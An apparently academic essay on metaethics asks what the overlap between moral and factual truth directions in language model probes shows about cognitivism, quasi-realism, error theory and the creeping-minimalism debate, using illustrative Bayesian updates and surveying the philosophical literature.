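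This shared moral component doesn't conflict with an overlap between moral and factual verdicts. A probe that detects whether a sentence is about loyalty can give the same reading to a sentence that condemns betrayal and one that excuses it. A model could represent both as moral and still represent accepting one of them the way it represents accepting a fact. Reblitz-Richardson also leaves open whether the component marks morality as such or just emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. If it marks emotional charge, expressivists could cite the finding in their favor, although a model can represent a sentence as upsetting without disapproving of anything.

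## How far should the overlap shift anyone's view of moral judgment?

Ying and colleagues measured only a partial overlap, and it is unclear how much of it concerns moral verdicts. If further research resolved these doubts and found that one direction separates acceptable from unacceptable moral claims about as well as it separates true from false factual ones, that would be some evidence for cognitivism. The strength of that evidence would depend on how likely the same result would be if a rival view were true.

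### Four views and one result

Even a striking result favours one view over another only if it was more likely on that view than on the other.

An undecided person might give moral realism a 35% chance of being right, error theory 15%, quasi-realism 35%, and Ayer's early emotivism 15%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

She then estimates how likely researchers were to find a strong overlap if each view is right. If moral judgments are beliefs, a model that learned from people's writing would probably treat moral claims much like other claims, so she says 80%. She doesn't say 100% because models may keep separate directions for separate subjects. Error theory is also a cognitivist view, so she gives it 80% too. Quasi-realists expect people to assert, deny and reason with moral sentences as they do with factual ones, but they may not be able to explain this, so she says 75%. For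 early emotivism she says 30%, because booing has little in common with stating a fact.

To update, she multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the total, 0.7075.

| View | Before | Chance of strong overlap if the view is right | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Error theory | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Quasi-realism | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.37 |
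| Early emotivism | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

The result raises the probability of cognitivism, which covers realism and error theory, from 50% to about 57%. It also slightly raises the probability of quasi-realism, the kind of noncognitivism that most noncognitivists now hold. Both increases come entirely from early emotivism.

How far someone should move therefore depends mainly on how seriously she took emotivism. If she gave it 40%, with 25% each for realism and quasi-realism and 10% for error theory, cognitivism would rise from 35% to 48%. If she had already ruled out emotivism and kept the other three views in the same proportions, cognitivism would rise from 59% to 60%. Few philosophers are emotivists today, so most people who follow the debate should move by closer to one point than thirteen.

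The likelihoods affect the final probabilities only through their ratios. If a strong overlap had been half as likely on every view, the final probabilities would be the same. So stressing how surprising the overlap is helps the cognitivist only if it is more surprising on her opponents' view than on hers.

### Does quasi-realism predict the overlap?

A cognitivist may think that 75% is too generous. Whenever someone discovers another similarity between moral and factual claims, quasi-realists can add it to the list of things to explain. This would be accommodation, or fitting a theory to a result already known, which many people think supports a theory less than prediction does.

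Neither quasi-realists such as Blackburn and Gibbard nor the realists predicted anything about the activations of language models, so the test is whether their existing theories made the overlap likely. Quasi-realists have held for decades that moral sentences can be negated, placed after "if" and used as premises just as factual sentences can. If a system also handles acceptance of both kinds of sentence in the same way, which cognitivists must assume too, we should expect overlap.

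The expectation holds only if the quasi-realist programme succeeds. Suppose attitudes can't do everything that quasi-realists need them to do. Someone who still thinks that moral sentences express attitudes then has little left except something like emotivism. The figure of 75% already allows for this. It is what we get from a 90% chance that the programme succeeds, in which case overlap is as likely as on cognitivism, and a 10% chance that it fails, in which case overlap is as likely as on emotivism:

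0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Someone who shares Schroeder's doubts about "might" and "most" may put the programme's chance of success at only 50%. The likelihood then falls to 0.55, and quasi-realism ends at 30% and cognitivism at 63%. This is a larger shift, but most of it comes from doubts about the programme that philosophers had long before anyone probed a language model.

Readers can also easily count such doubts twice. The Frege-Geach problem is a familiar reason to give quasi-realism a low starting probability. If "quasi-realism" means the theory on which the programme works, doubts about whether it works belong in that starting probability. The likelihood of the overlap given quasi-realism should then be 80%, the same as given cognitivism, so the overlap doesn't favour either theory.

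Even if researchers found a strong overlap in a hundred more models, the odds of quasi-realism against cognitivism could fall by at most a tenth. If the programme succeeds, quasi-realists should have expected each of those results as much as cognitivists did, so the extra results can only eliminate the 10% possibility that the programme fails.

If the quasi-realist says that strong overlap was 75% likely on her view, she also has to accept that its absence was 25% likely. She can't then argue that, because attitudes differ from beliefs, separate representations would have fit her view just as well. With the original numbers, finding no strong overlap would have raised the probability of early emotivism from 15% to 36%, and lowered cognitivism from 50% to 34% and quasi-realism from 35% to 30%. These shifts are larger than the ones that finding strong overlap produces.

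That calculation assumes that only moral claims would be represented separately, which might not be true. Azizian and colleagues found that truth probes often fail to carry over from one non-moral task to another. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Marks and Tegmark found cases where the truth direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. That difference isn't taken to show that negative statements such as "Paris is not in Spain" express attitudes. Separation would count against cognitivism only if moral claims were further from factual claims than different kinds of factual claims are from one another.

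### Is a shared representation a mark of belief?

A cognitivist could argue more directly that working the same way across subjects is part of what makes a representation a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria may seem to support this. They propose that a representation in a language model is belief-like to the extent that it meets requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for every subject. If a model stored truth along one line but reversed the direction for some subjects, that would count as two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because a uniform representation lets researchers work out what a model believes on questions where nobody knows the answer. They allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of belief.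 So uniformity makes beliefs easier to find, but they don't claim that it distinguishes beliefs from other states a model might represent uniformly.

Nor do the other three requirements make that distinction in the moral case.

- **Accuracy** means that the representation should be right about matters on which we expect the model to be right. Researchers can test this only where the answers are settled, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude questions like whether humans have free will. Most interesting moral questions would have to go too. Uncontroversial ones like "Cruelty is wrong" could stay, but they can't separate truth from common opinion.
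- **Coherence** means that the representation should give the same verdict when a sentence is reworded, and should work for combinations such as "Lying is wrong and Paris is in France". Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans were built to deliver exactly this.
- **Use** means that the model should rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model that stops representing umbrellas as keeping people dry recommends a newspaper for the rain. Similarly, a model that stopped representing lying as wrong might lie more. But that is also what we would expect if the representation carried disapproval of lying.

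A minimalist can say that moral judgments are beliefs without any of these tests, because the belief schema already entitles her to say so. If moral representations in a model turn out to meet all four requirements, she can welcome the result and still hold that the state is fundamentally disapproval.

A cognitivist needs a more demanding notion of belief to reach a conclusion that a quasi-realist would reject. Pölzler and Wright (2020) explain in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism* that philosophers typically distinguish beliefs from desires by their functional role. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires lead people to make the world fit them. The paper illustrates this with Elizabeth Anscombe's case of a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his cart. The shopper's list is like a desire, and the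 detective's notes are like a belief.

The shopper's list and the detective's notes could both read "butter, eggs, bread". If the cart contains margarine instead of butter, the shopper should change what is in the cart, while the detective should change the notes. Someone who could only read the words would find complete overlap and could not tell which was which. Researchers using a probe are in much the same position, because the probe detects what a state contains but not what the state is for.

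Attributing belief in this sense to a model also requires more evidence than probes have supplied for plain facts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish internal representations from dispositions to act, both of which nearly every theory of belief requires. They argue that language models have robust representations. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when the researchers edited the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for dispositions to act suggestive, particularly the evidence from games, but inconclusive.

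If they are right, a model's verdict on Paris may not be a belief in the full sense, which weakens the inference from facts to morals. The lack of a disposition to act would also be a problem for anyone who wants to say that a model disapproves of cruelty, since an attitude without any such disposition is at least as odd as a belief without one.

### From models to people

Even if a model's moral states were beliefs, people's moral judgments might not be. The overlap is evidence about people only because their states of mind affect what they write, and their writing shapes the model that researchers probe. A difference between belief and attitude that left no trace in writing therefore couldn't show up in the probe results. Quasi-realists say this difference leaves little trace in what people assert, deny and infer, which is most of what a model has to learn from.

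Tracking the usual moral verdicts helps a model predict text whatever "wrong" expresses. Suppose our undecided person thinks there is a 50% chance that this alone explains how a model comes to encode moral claims, in which case strong overlap is 80% likely on every view. The likelihood of strong overlap then rises to 77.5% on quasi-realism and 55% on emotivism, and the person's confidence in cognitivism about human judgment rises only from 50% to 53%.

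Some psychologists have applied the overlap argument to people, with the opposite result. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested, roughly, that people experience moral demands as coming from outside them partly because moral thinking borrowed processes that evolved for representing the world. Theriault and Young (2018) replied that, if so, the ways people process morals and facts should overlap significantly. Both had worked on *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences* (Theriault, Waytz and colleagues, 2017), which set out to improve on earlier research that used only a handful of moral examples. Theriault and Young report that people perceived moral claims as akin to preferences and that their brains represented them that way too, though some moral claims may seem more objective than others.

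A cognitivist who is impressed by overlap in Llama ought to find this troubling, since it concerns humans. She can reply that similar brain activity need not mean similar states. For instance, both "Lying is wrong" and "Jazz is better than opera" may prompt people to think about who would disagree, and that could produce similar brain scans. But noncognitivists can make the same reply about overlap in language models.

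In *No Moral Truth in the Mind*, Richter, Lescoeur and colleagues (2023) also argue that moral and factual judgments differ in kind because people process them differently. Repeating a statement makes it seem more likely to be true, and repeating a description of a moral transgression makes the transgression seem less wrong. They found that repetition affected truth judgments more than moral ones, and took this to contradict the philosophical view that moral judgments state facts about reality. The work was a conference poster whose abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the effect sizes, and no full paper seems to have followed, so it is weak evidence.

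Their inference would be doubtful even if the effect were large. Someone who hears about the same storm every day for a week may become surer that it happened and less impressed by how severe it was, and the two changes may differ in size. Yet "There was a storm" and "The storm was severe" both express beliefs. Similarly, whether a company harmed animals and how wrong that was are different questions. A fairer comparison would repeat "Harming animals for profit is wrong" and ask people how true it is. Even that comparison would need to account for the fact that repetition moves some factual judgments less than others, and has little effect on claims that people find absurd.

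Other evidence from people supports cognitivism. Pölzler and Wright taught participants to tell truth-apt sentences from others and had them practise on examples such as "Garlic lowers cholesterol" and "Yikes!" Of the 117 participants analysed, 73% then said that moral sentences in general are truth-apt. When participants considered particular sentences that they regarded as moral, 76% of their answers favoured truth-aptness. This figure ranged from 86% for a claim that equal distributions of wealth are more just to 62% for a version of the golden rule. The overall figures were slightly higher among the 62 participants who best understood the task.

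They considered the reply that these participants were really deflationists, but rejected it mainly because of how people explained their answers. Only one of the 86 people who called moral sentences truth-apt gave an explanation that suggested deflationism or objected to how the study defined truth. By contrast, 63% of the explanations included wording like "moral sentences state facts" or "express how things are".

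This doesn't refute the reply. The instructions had defined truth-apt sentences in nearly those words, so participants may have been repeating what they had just learned. A minimalist would also say that "Cruelty is wrong" states a fact and expresses how things are. Every practice sentence that was not truth-apt was a command or an exclamation, so participants who sorted sentences by grammar alone would have got them all right, and would then have grouped the moral sentences with the one about garlic. Pölzler and Wright tried to measure deflationism separately. One attempt confused the participants, and in the other, people answered the same way whether the question was about an act being wrong or about the sentence "It is wrong" being true, as both deflationists and correspondence theorists would expect.

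The result also seems to depend on how researchers ask the question. In a 2008 experiment by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, which Pölzler and Wright discuss, people could call a moral statement true, false, or "an opinion or attitude", and 62% chose the last option. Pölzler and Wright object that "opinion" can also mean a belief one is unsure of. That seems right, so the direct evidence about people is mixed, and we can't simply add the evidence from models to one side.

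### Could someone argue a model out of its moral beliefs?

In the example, the probability of error theory rises from 15% to 17%. Realism and error theory make the overlap equally likely, so the evidence can't favour one over the other, and error theory keeps its 30% share of cognitivism's probability however much evidence of this kind comes in. So even if cognitivism were clearly established, it might not make a model's morality as secure as some hope, because an argument for error theory could still lead the model to give up its moral beliefs.

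Blackburn answered Mackie's error theory in 1985 with a thought experiment. If moral language contained a mistake, sensible people who noticed it would still need to express attitudes, discuss them, and press them on one another. They would want a replacement that met these needs without the mistake. Blackburn called using this replacement "shmoralizing". People who shmoralized would argue about whether cruelty was shmwrong, reason with "if" and "not", and insist that cruelty would be shmwrong even if everyone approved of it. It is hard to see how this would differ from what people already do, and so where the mistake was. Mackie himself defended some moral judgments at length in the same book where he argued that all of them are false.

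An error theorist can respond that two practices may look the same even though only one of them rests on a mistake. An atheist who finds prayer calming might use the same words as a believer, and the believer could still be wrong that anyone is listening. We know roughly how to tell the two apart. The believer would lose her reason for praying if she became convinced that nobody was listening, while the atheist already thinks so and prays anyway. The corresponding question about morality is what people would do if they became convinced that there were no moral facts.

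On a quasi-realist account, arguments about what sorts of properties the universe contains shouldn't change anyone's moral views. By the property schema, "Nothing has the property of being wrong" amounts to "Nothing is wrong", which is itself a moral claim. Accepting it would mean no longer disapproving of anything, and those arguments give no reason to do that. A quasi-realist can still be persuaded by arguments that bear on a particular moral view, such as one showing that she has a fact wrong, and a developer would presumably want a model to remain open to them.

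This describes how it would be reasonable to respond, but people aren't always reasonable. Some readers conclude from arguments like Mackie's that they may as well do as they please. A model has learned from their writing and from the writing of people who shrugged the arguments off, so it might continue a conversation in either way, whichever theory of moral judgment is correct. Finding out how a model would respond in practice needs a separate experiment. Researchers could give a model the best case for error theory, check whether its internal verdict on "Cruelty is wrong" changes, and then see whether it becomes more willing to help with something cruel.

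## If quasi-realists accept moral truth, what still separates them from realists?

Realists plainly differ from error theorists, who think that nothing is morally wrong. It is harder to say how realists differ from quasi-realists, who now accept nearly everything that realists say about morality. If no difference remains, no fact about a model could favor one view over the other, however good the probes become. The undecided person who gave realism 35% and quasi-realism another 35% would also have mistakenly counted one view as two.

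### How the difference went missing

James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Early expressivists could easily distinguish themselves from realists by denying that there are moral facts and that moral sentences describe anything or express beliefs. A quasi-realist who accepts the four minimalist schemas has to withdraw all these denials. The realist Richard Boyd defined moral realism by three theses, and Simpson (2017) reports in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* that Blackburn accepted all three exactly as Boyd had stated them.

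Moving the disagreement from truth to description doesn't preserve it, because minimalists have a schema for description too. An expressivist might concede that "Lying is wrong" is true but deny that it describes lying. On the minimalist schema, though, a sentence describes lying as wrong if and only if it means that lying is wrong. "Lying is wrong" means that, so it describes lying as wrong. The same argument applies to "refers to" and "states a fact", because these notions are tied just as closely to truth or meaning.

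Philosophers disagree about whose problem this is. Many think it is a problem for expressivists, because they have lost what made their view distinctive. Blackburn has sometimes claimed it is a problem for realists, because minimalism leaves their position without content of its own. Dreier thinks it is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the debate, which would include anyone who wants to bring evidence to it.

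### Explaining what a moral judgment is

Dreier's own solution is that the two sides explain moral belief differently. Both can accept that Judith believes that knowledge is good, but they disagree about what her having this belief consists in. A realist will mention goodness, perhaps saying that Judith stands in some relation to knowledge and to the property of being good. An expressivist will mention only a desire-like attitude that Judith has towards knowledge.

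The expressivist can then add that Judith's state is a belief, that it represents knowledge as good, and that it may be true. She only has to deny that any of this gives the state its content. The two explanations of the word "good" run in opposite directions:

- On one realist account, "good" means *good* because it represents things as good, and it represents things as good because people's use of it tracks goodness.
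- On an expressivist account, "good" represents things as good because it means *good*, and it means *good* because people use it to express approval.

Philosophers call this kind of solution explanationism. It is attractive because no schema seems able to remove the difference between realists and quasi-realists. A schema may require an expressivist to accept that there is a property of goodness, but it doesn't require her to explain anything with it. Blackburn had suggested something similar in 1993, when he wrote that "how you get to say it", not what you end up saying, defines a philosopher's position.

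Dreier asks what it is to have a moral belief, not how someone came to have it. Judith could have learned hers from her teachers whether it is a relation to goodness or an attitude towards knowledge.

### Beliefs about things that don't exist

Matthew Chrisman raised a difficulty about false beliefs in 2008. If Suzy falsely believes that a certain act of torture is permissible, a realist can't explain her belief as a relation to the fact that the act is permissible, because there is no such fact. The natural reply is that her belief involves the concept of permissibility, and that this concept is related to the property of permissibility, which other acts do have.

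An error theorist can't say the same about wrongness, because she thinks nothing has that property, and she may doubt that it exists at all. If she leaves it out of her explanation, Dreier's test wrongly puts her with the expressivists. Error theorists think moral beliefs are like the nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's belief in Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. His belief had no planet to be related to, but it was still an attempt to describe what the solar system contains.

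Simpson therefore contrasts expressivists with representationalists instead of realists. Representationalists think we have to treat moral judgments as representing things in order to explain them, and they include both realists and error theorists. This contrast is also more useful for judging what overlap shows, because the conclusion inferred from overlap is cognitivism, which error theorists accept. On this version of explanationism, the expressivist's explanation of moral judgments leaves out both representation and anything that representation might plausibly consist in, such as causal tracking.

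### Can expressivists say that moral judgments track the truth?

A realist may think that we learn to say "wrong" in response to wrongness, just as we learn to say "red" in response to red things. Christine Tiefensee argued in 2016 that expressivists can agree, so this kind of tracking may not separate the two views. Suppose Ruth nearly always gets moral questions right, and would have given a different verdict on an act if its moral status had been different. Expressivists who accept moral truth think there are right answers for Ruth to get, so they can say that her judgments track wrongness.

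A realist could make the stronger demand that wrongness cause Ruth's judgments. Tiefensee thinks this demand is either too strong or too weak. If it means that Ruth has a special moral sense which wrongness acts on, many realists will reject it along with the expressivists. If it means only that wrongness is nothing over and above some natural feature, such as causing pain, and that this feature causes Ruth's judgments, an expressivist can accept it. "What makes an act wrong is the pain it causes" is a moral claim, and the expressivist may well hold the attitude it expresses.

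Tiefensee makes the same objection to Chrisman's own way of separating the views. Chrisman proposed that realists treat moral claims as conclusions of theoretical reasoning, which give us knowledge about the world, while expressivists treat them as conclusions of practical reasoning, which concern how to act in it. But an expressivist with minimalist notions of truth and the world can also say that true moral claims give us knowledge about the world.

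Simpson replies to both objections by returning to explanation. The expressivist can grant that Ruth tracks wrongness while denying that this is what gives her the concept. This seems right, since people with terrible moral judgment have the concept too. The expressivist can also grant that moral claims are theoretical as well as practical, and say that they get their meaning from the practical side. Tiefensee's examples do show how little follows from finding that someone's verdicts are reliable, and the same would be true of a model whose verdicts on moral questions were almost always correct.

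### A dilemma about tables and cruelty

David Taylor saw a problem in combining explanationism with minimalism. A minimalist about representation thinks that "table" represents tables because of what it means, and that representation never explains meaning. So if expressivists are, as explanationism holds, people who deny that representation explains the meaning of moral words, a minimalist has to be an expressivist about tables as well. Taylor concludes that something is wrong with deflationism.

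In *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, Golub is more sympathetic to deflationism and makes the point one half of a dilemma. Quasi-realists such as Blackburn and Gibbard want to be realists about tables but not ordinary realists about morality. A good test of realism should allow that combination. It should also use only notions that deflationists accept, because the question is what separates the views once everyone talks as a deflationist does.

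On one reading, the test asks whether representation in general explains what words mean. Deflationists will answer no for both "table" and "cruel", so the test can't distinguish the two words. On the other reading, it asks only whether causal tracking explains what words mean. Deflationists can answer yes for "table", because tracking is an ordinary causal relation that needs no special theory of truth, and no for "wrong". But non-naturalist realists will also answer no for "wrong", because they hold that moral properties are real but cause nothing. The test would therefore group some of the most committed realists with the expressivists.

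One might combine the two readings and count as a realist anyone who gives either kind of explanation. Golub replies that the non-naturalist's explanations still rely on a notion that deflationists reject. His example is David Enoch, who thinks "wrong" refers to wrongness because this makes best sense of our rule that someone who believes an act is wrong should intend not to do it. Enoch adds that evolution happened to push us towards valuing what is in fact valuable, such as reciprocity. Enoch's account needs reference to be a substantial relation between a word and a property that has no effects, and deflationists don't believe in any such relation.

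Golub concludes that expressivists who are thoroughgoing deflationists should call themselves realists, without the "quasi". He welcomes this because they could then keep both the realist's moral truths and the expressivist's explanation of why moral judgments move people to act. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the deflationism being thoroughgoing. Someone who accepts deflationism about truth and facts, but not about representation, can still say that beliefs represent the world, that desires direct us to change it, and that realists and expressivists disagree about which of the two moral judgments resemble. This more limited deflationism is reasonable, since the case for deflationism is much stronger for truth than for belief.

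### Does the explanation mention wrongness?

In *Creeping Minimalism and Subject Matter* (2020), Simpson grants that his earlier test was too vague because it relied on an open-ended list of notions that count as representational. His new test is whether a philosopher's explanation of a judgment mentions what the judgment is about. For example, explaining the belief that lying is wrong as disapproval of lying doesn't mention wrongness, but explaining it as representing lying as wrong does.

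Mentioning wrongness doesn't commit anyone to its existence, so error theorists now fall on the representationalist side, as they should. The test doesn't require wrongness to cause anything, so non-naturalists also fall on that side if they say, for example, that moral belief involves a basic concept of wrongness. Simpson doesn't accept that a solution must make every realist's view compatible with minimalism. If a non-naturalist can't explain moral belief without a notion of reference that minimalists reject, that is a disagreement between the non-naturalist and minimalists, not a flaw in the test.

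The test also works outside ethics. Some philosophers, following Hume, think that to believe one thing causes another is to expect the second when one meets the first. Others think it is to believe that the first raises the chance of the second. The Humeans describe a habit of expectation and don't mention causation. Their opponents do mention it, though without using the word, because they think that causing something is raising its chance.

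The test has trouble with expressivists who don't think they can describe the relevant attitude without moral words. Suppose we ask one of them what kind of disapproval "Lying is wrong" expresses, given that people also disapprove of ugly shirts and rash investments. She might answer that it is the kind that goes with guilt and blame, and that nobody can explain guilt without mentioning the thought of having done wrong. Because her explanation mentions wrongness, the test counts her as a representationalist, even though she still thinks that moral judgment is at bottom an attitude and just doesn't think we can reduce that attitude to anything simpler.

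A defender of the test could reply that this expressivist uses "wrong" to pick out the attitude, while a realist uses it to explain the attitude's content. That may well be so, but we would then need a way to tell when a mention of wrongness is explanatory, which is close to the question the test was supposed to answer. Each version of explanationism has dealt with the counterexamples to the previous one and then faced new ones. Some philosophers infer that we should stop looking for the line. It would be equally reasonable to infer that expressivists are too varied for a one-sentence definition, but that Gibbard and Enoch, say, still clearly differ.

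### Two problems under one name

Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, thinks that this literature has treated two questions as one. The first is how realists and quasi-realists differ if minimalism is correct. The second is how they differ given that quasi-realists accept minimalism and realists don't. A realist can dismiss the first question by rejecting minimalism, but she can't dismiss the second, because quasi-realists accept minimalism even if she thinks they shouldn't. Akhlaghi therefore considers the second question the more serious problem.

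One seemingly easy answer, which Akhlaghi calls Bifurcation, is that realists think moral claims are true in a robust sense, perhaps by corresponding to moral reality, while quasi-realists think they are true only in the minimal sense. Akhlaghi argues that many quasi-realists can't accept this answer because they think the correspondence theory of truth is meaningless, not just false. They therefore can't use it to say what realists believe.

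Dreier's solution avoids the word "true", but some realists will reject it. They take their main claim to be about what exists, and they think believing in a robust kind of moral truth is part of what makes them realists. They think that locating their disagreement with Blackburn in the explanation of what words mean changes the subject. Akhlaghi therefore concludes that both sides cannot accept the same solution to the harder problem. He leaves open whether we need a solution that both can accept.

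Much depends on the claim that robust truth makes no sense. Simpson offers a comparison with behaviourism, the view that mental states are just patterns of behaviour. When a dualist says that mental states are more than behaviour, a behaviourist understands her and thinks she is wrong. He doesn't take her to be saying that behaviour is more than behaviour. A minimalist can likewise understand a realist who says that "wrong" gets its meaning from causal contact with wrongness, because we all know what causes are. A non-naturalist realist is harder to understand, because she says that the relation isn't causal and may not be able to say much about what it is. The impasse is therefore worse between quasi-realists and non-naturalists than between quasi-realists and realists who identify moral properties with natural ones.

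An experimenter may not need a description of the dispute that both sides accept. If naturalist realists and expressivists attribute moral judgments to different causes, she can look for those causes and leave philosophers to argue about whether she has tested realism. She is in a worse position if the realist's claim has no consequences for what goes on in anyone's head. Non-naturalists who think that wrongness has no effects come close to making such a claim.

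### What if factual claims are in the same position?

Taylor objected that deflationism would make us expressivists about tables. Huw Price and David Macarthur accept this conclusion, and their view is called global expressivism. If representation doesn't explain what any sentence means, we have to explain "The table is brown" the same way we explain "Cruelty is wrong", by saying what people do with it.

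Global expressivists think people can use sentences about different subjects for very different purposes. They may use a sentence about a table to pass on what they have seen, and a moral sentence to influence how others act. So global expressivists don't think that "The table is brown" expresses approval of brown tables. Price was already arguing in 1994 that we shouldn't think of ethics as less factual than everything else, because no area of language has the kind of factuality that ethics was supposed to lack. Blackburn and Gibbard are more cautious, and still explain words for everyday objects by their causal relations to those objects.

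Price still wants to say what is different about tables, and to do this he separates two things that we might mean by "representation".

- Something *e-represents* when its job is to "co-vary with some (typically) external environmental condition", as a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature. (The "e" is for "environment" or "external".)
- Something *i-represents* when it has the role in inference that makes it a claim, so that people can assert it, deny it, and draw conclusions from it. (The "i" is for "inference" or "internal".)

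A thermometer e-represents the temperature because its function is to vary with it. It doesn't i-represent the temperature, because its reading can't follow "if" or serve as a premise until someone puts it into a sentence. The sentence "The table is brown" both e-represents and i-represents. Expressivists say that "Cruelty is wrong" only i-represents, since it can serve as a premise in Geach's argument but its function isn't to vary with some condition in the environment.

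This pair of notions doesn't settle who is a realist. Tiefensee points out that non-naturalist realists also deny that moral claims vary with anything that acts on us. Simpson adds that a word might e-represent something even if that doesn't explain the word's meaning. The pair is more helpful for deciding what a probe has found.

### Which kind of representation does a truth probe detect?

A truth probe sorts sentences by whether a model treats them as true, or at least as acceptable. Having this status is part of what it takes to i-represent. A system that accepts a claim is ready to assert it and reason from it, and it can accept "Cruelty is wrong" as easily as "Paris is in France". The evidence is incomplete, though, because a probe can sort a claim correctly even if the model draws no conclusions from it. To show that a state plays the full role, researchers would have to check, for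 instance, that when a model comes to accept that lying is wrong, it also comes to accept what follows from that.

The probe alone gives no evidence that the state e-represents anything. To find out whether a thermometer responds to temperature, we warm the room and watch the reading. Researchers who probe a model change the sentence, from "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Spain", but leave the world as it is. The small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on their four-token language developed a truth direction without any direct or indirect contact with a country.

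We have good reason to think that a large model's verdicts on cities depend on the cities. If Paris had been in Spain, people would have written that it was, and the model would have learned something different. But our evidence for this comes from an atlas and from what we know about how people write and how models learn. The probe would give the same reading even if the training text had been a consistent fiction.

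Moral claims can't be checked against anything like an atlas. The labels come from people's verdicts, so a successful moral probe shows that the model's states vary with what people accept. Human opinion is a real condition in the environment, but expressivists have never denied that people have moral opinions. A realist could say, as she did of Paris, that if cruelty hadn't been wrong, people would have written something else. The quasi-realist may agree, because cruelty would have had to be quite different, perhaps painless, for it not to be wrong. They would then disagree about whether wrongness or only the pain explains what people wrote.

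When moral and factual claims share a truth direction in a language model, the natural conclusion is that they have a similar status in the model's assertions and inferences.

### What could further evidence be evidence of?

If the explanationists are right, realists and quasi-realists differ over what gives a moral state its content. The state's position in a model's activation space is compatible with either explanation, so researchers would have to study what produces the state and what it does in the model. They would also need a further argument, because they would be measuring causes, while Dreier asked what having the state consists in. They might argue that a state whose only function is to steer conduct is an attitude, whatever produced it. Philosophers would have to supply that premise, and the measurements could then show whether the state in a given model has only that function.

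If Golub is right, part of the dispute isn't empirical. A realist and an expressivist who are both deflationists could agree on every fact about a model, including how its moral states arose and what they lead it to do, and disagree only about the name. The table that gave realism and quasi-realism separate rows, as if only one of them could be right, would then need to be redrawn. Expressivists of this kind think that moral thoughts guide action and don't have the job of responding to the environment, and this could still turn out to be false of a model. But many non-naturalists also deny that moral thoughts respond to the environment, so the discovery wouldn't count for or against realism as such. Akhlaghi's conclusion is less sweeping, because he doesn't say that the two views are the same. He warns that one side may take an experiment to be decisive while the other denies that it tested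 their disagreement.

If the global expressivists are right, the argument from overlap to cognitivism goes wrong at its second premise, that the states carrying factual verdicts are beliefs. They can accept this premise only in the sense in which moral judgments were already beliefs. We should then expect overlap, because "Paris is in France" and "Cruelty is wrong" both i-represent, and a truth probe compares them in that respect. A global expressivist could even argue in reverse that moral verdicts get their content from what people do with them, that factual verdicts share their representation, and that factual verdicts therefore get their content in the same way. This is no better than the cognitivist's version, since both assume that sharing a representation makes two states the same kind of state. To resist it, a cognitivist has to point to something the probe doesn't measure, such as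 the way beliefs about Paris depend on Paris, and then show that moral verdicts depend on something in a similar way.

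## Would the effect of moral representations on action tell the views apart?

A truth probe can show which claims a model accepts, but not how accepting them affects what the model does. Many expressivists think moral judgments differ from beliefs in how they affect action. Believing that Paris is in France affects what someone does only if she wants something that depends on it, such as a holiday there, whereas disapproving of cruelty is supposed to put her off cruelty whatever else she wants. Researchers could look for this difference directly by altering a model's internal states and observing what it then chooses.

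### The Humean argument

Philosophers describe the contrast as one between opposite directions of fit. People change their beliefs to fit the world, like Anscombe's detective correcting his notes, and change the world to fit their desires, like her shopper filling his cart.

Thinking that cruelty is wrong seems more like a desire than a belief. If Nora sees a neighbour beating his dog, she goes on thinking that cruelty is wrong and tries to stop him. But cognitivists say she believes that cruelty is wrong, not that it never happens, and the beating is no evidence against that belief. A reason to think cruelty acceptable would be evidence against it, but a quasi-realist would expect such a reason to weaken her disapproval too. Direction of fit doesn't settle the dispute by itself, so noncognitivists usually add a claim about motivation. The resulting argument goes back to David Hume.

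1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it.
2. No belief motivates by itself. It needs a desire, and a person can always have the belief without the desire.
3. So judging an act wrong is not just having a belief.

The first premise is motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgment and at least a minimal motivation. Other motives can outweigh this one, so a thief may think stealing is wrong and still steal because he needs the money.

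The second premise is the Humean theory of motivation. With the same belief that the soup contains meat, Nora will leave it if she wants to avoid meat and finish it if she likes meat.

### Four cognitivist replies

Externalists reject the first premise. Their usual example is the amoralist, who they think could sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and not care at all. They think most people do care because they also want to act rightly. Internalists answer that the amoralist is only reporting what other people call wrong.

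Michael Smith objected in 1994 that externalists can't easily explain why good people's motives change when their judgments do. Suppose a friend convinces Nora that eating meat is wrong, and she stops wanting to eat it. The externalist has to say she wanted all along to do whatever is right, and now avoids meat as a means to that. Smith thought this made her care about the wrong thing, since a good person cares about the animals and not just rightness. Externalists can reply that she may care about both, and that a general wish to act rightly is useful when she isn't yet sure what else to care about.

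Smith's own reply is that moral judgments are beliefs and are still linked to motivation. He thinks that judging an act wrong is, roughly, believing that one would want oneself not to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but lacks the desire is incoherent by her own standards, so in a rational person the belief brings the desire with it, without a separate wish to act rightly. Depression or weakness of will can break this connection.

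Other cognitivists reject the second premise and say that a moral judgment is a single state that both represents an act as wrong and moves the person to avoid it. Philosophers call such states besires. The main objection is that a depressed person can go on thinking that she ought to help a friend after losing all inclination to do so. If the inclination can vanish while the judgment remains, they seem to be two states.

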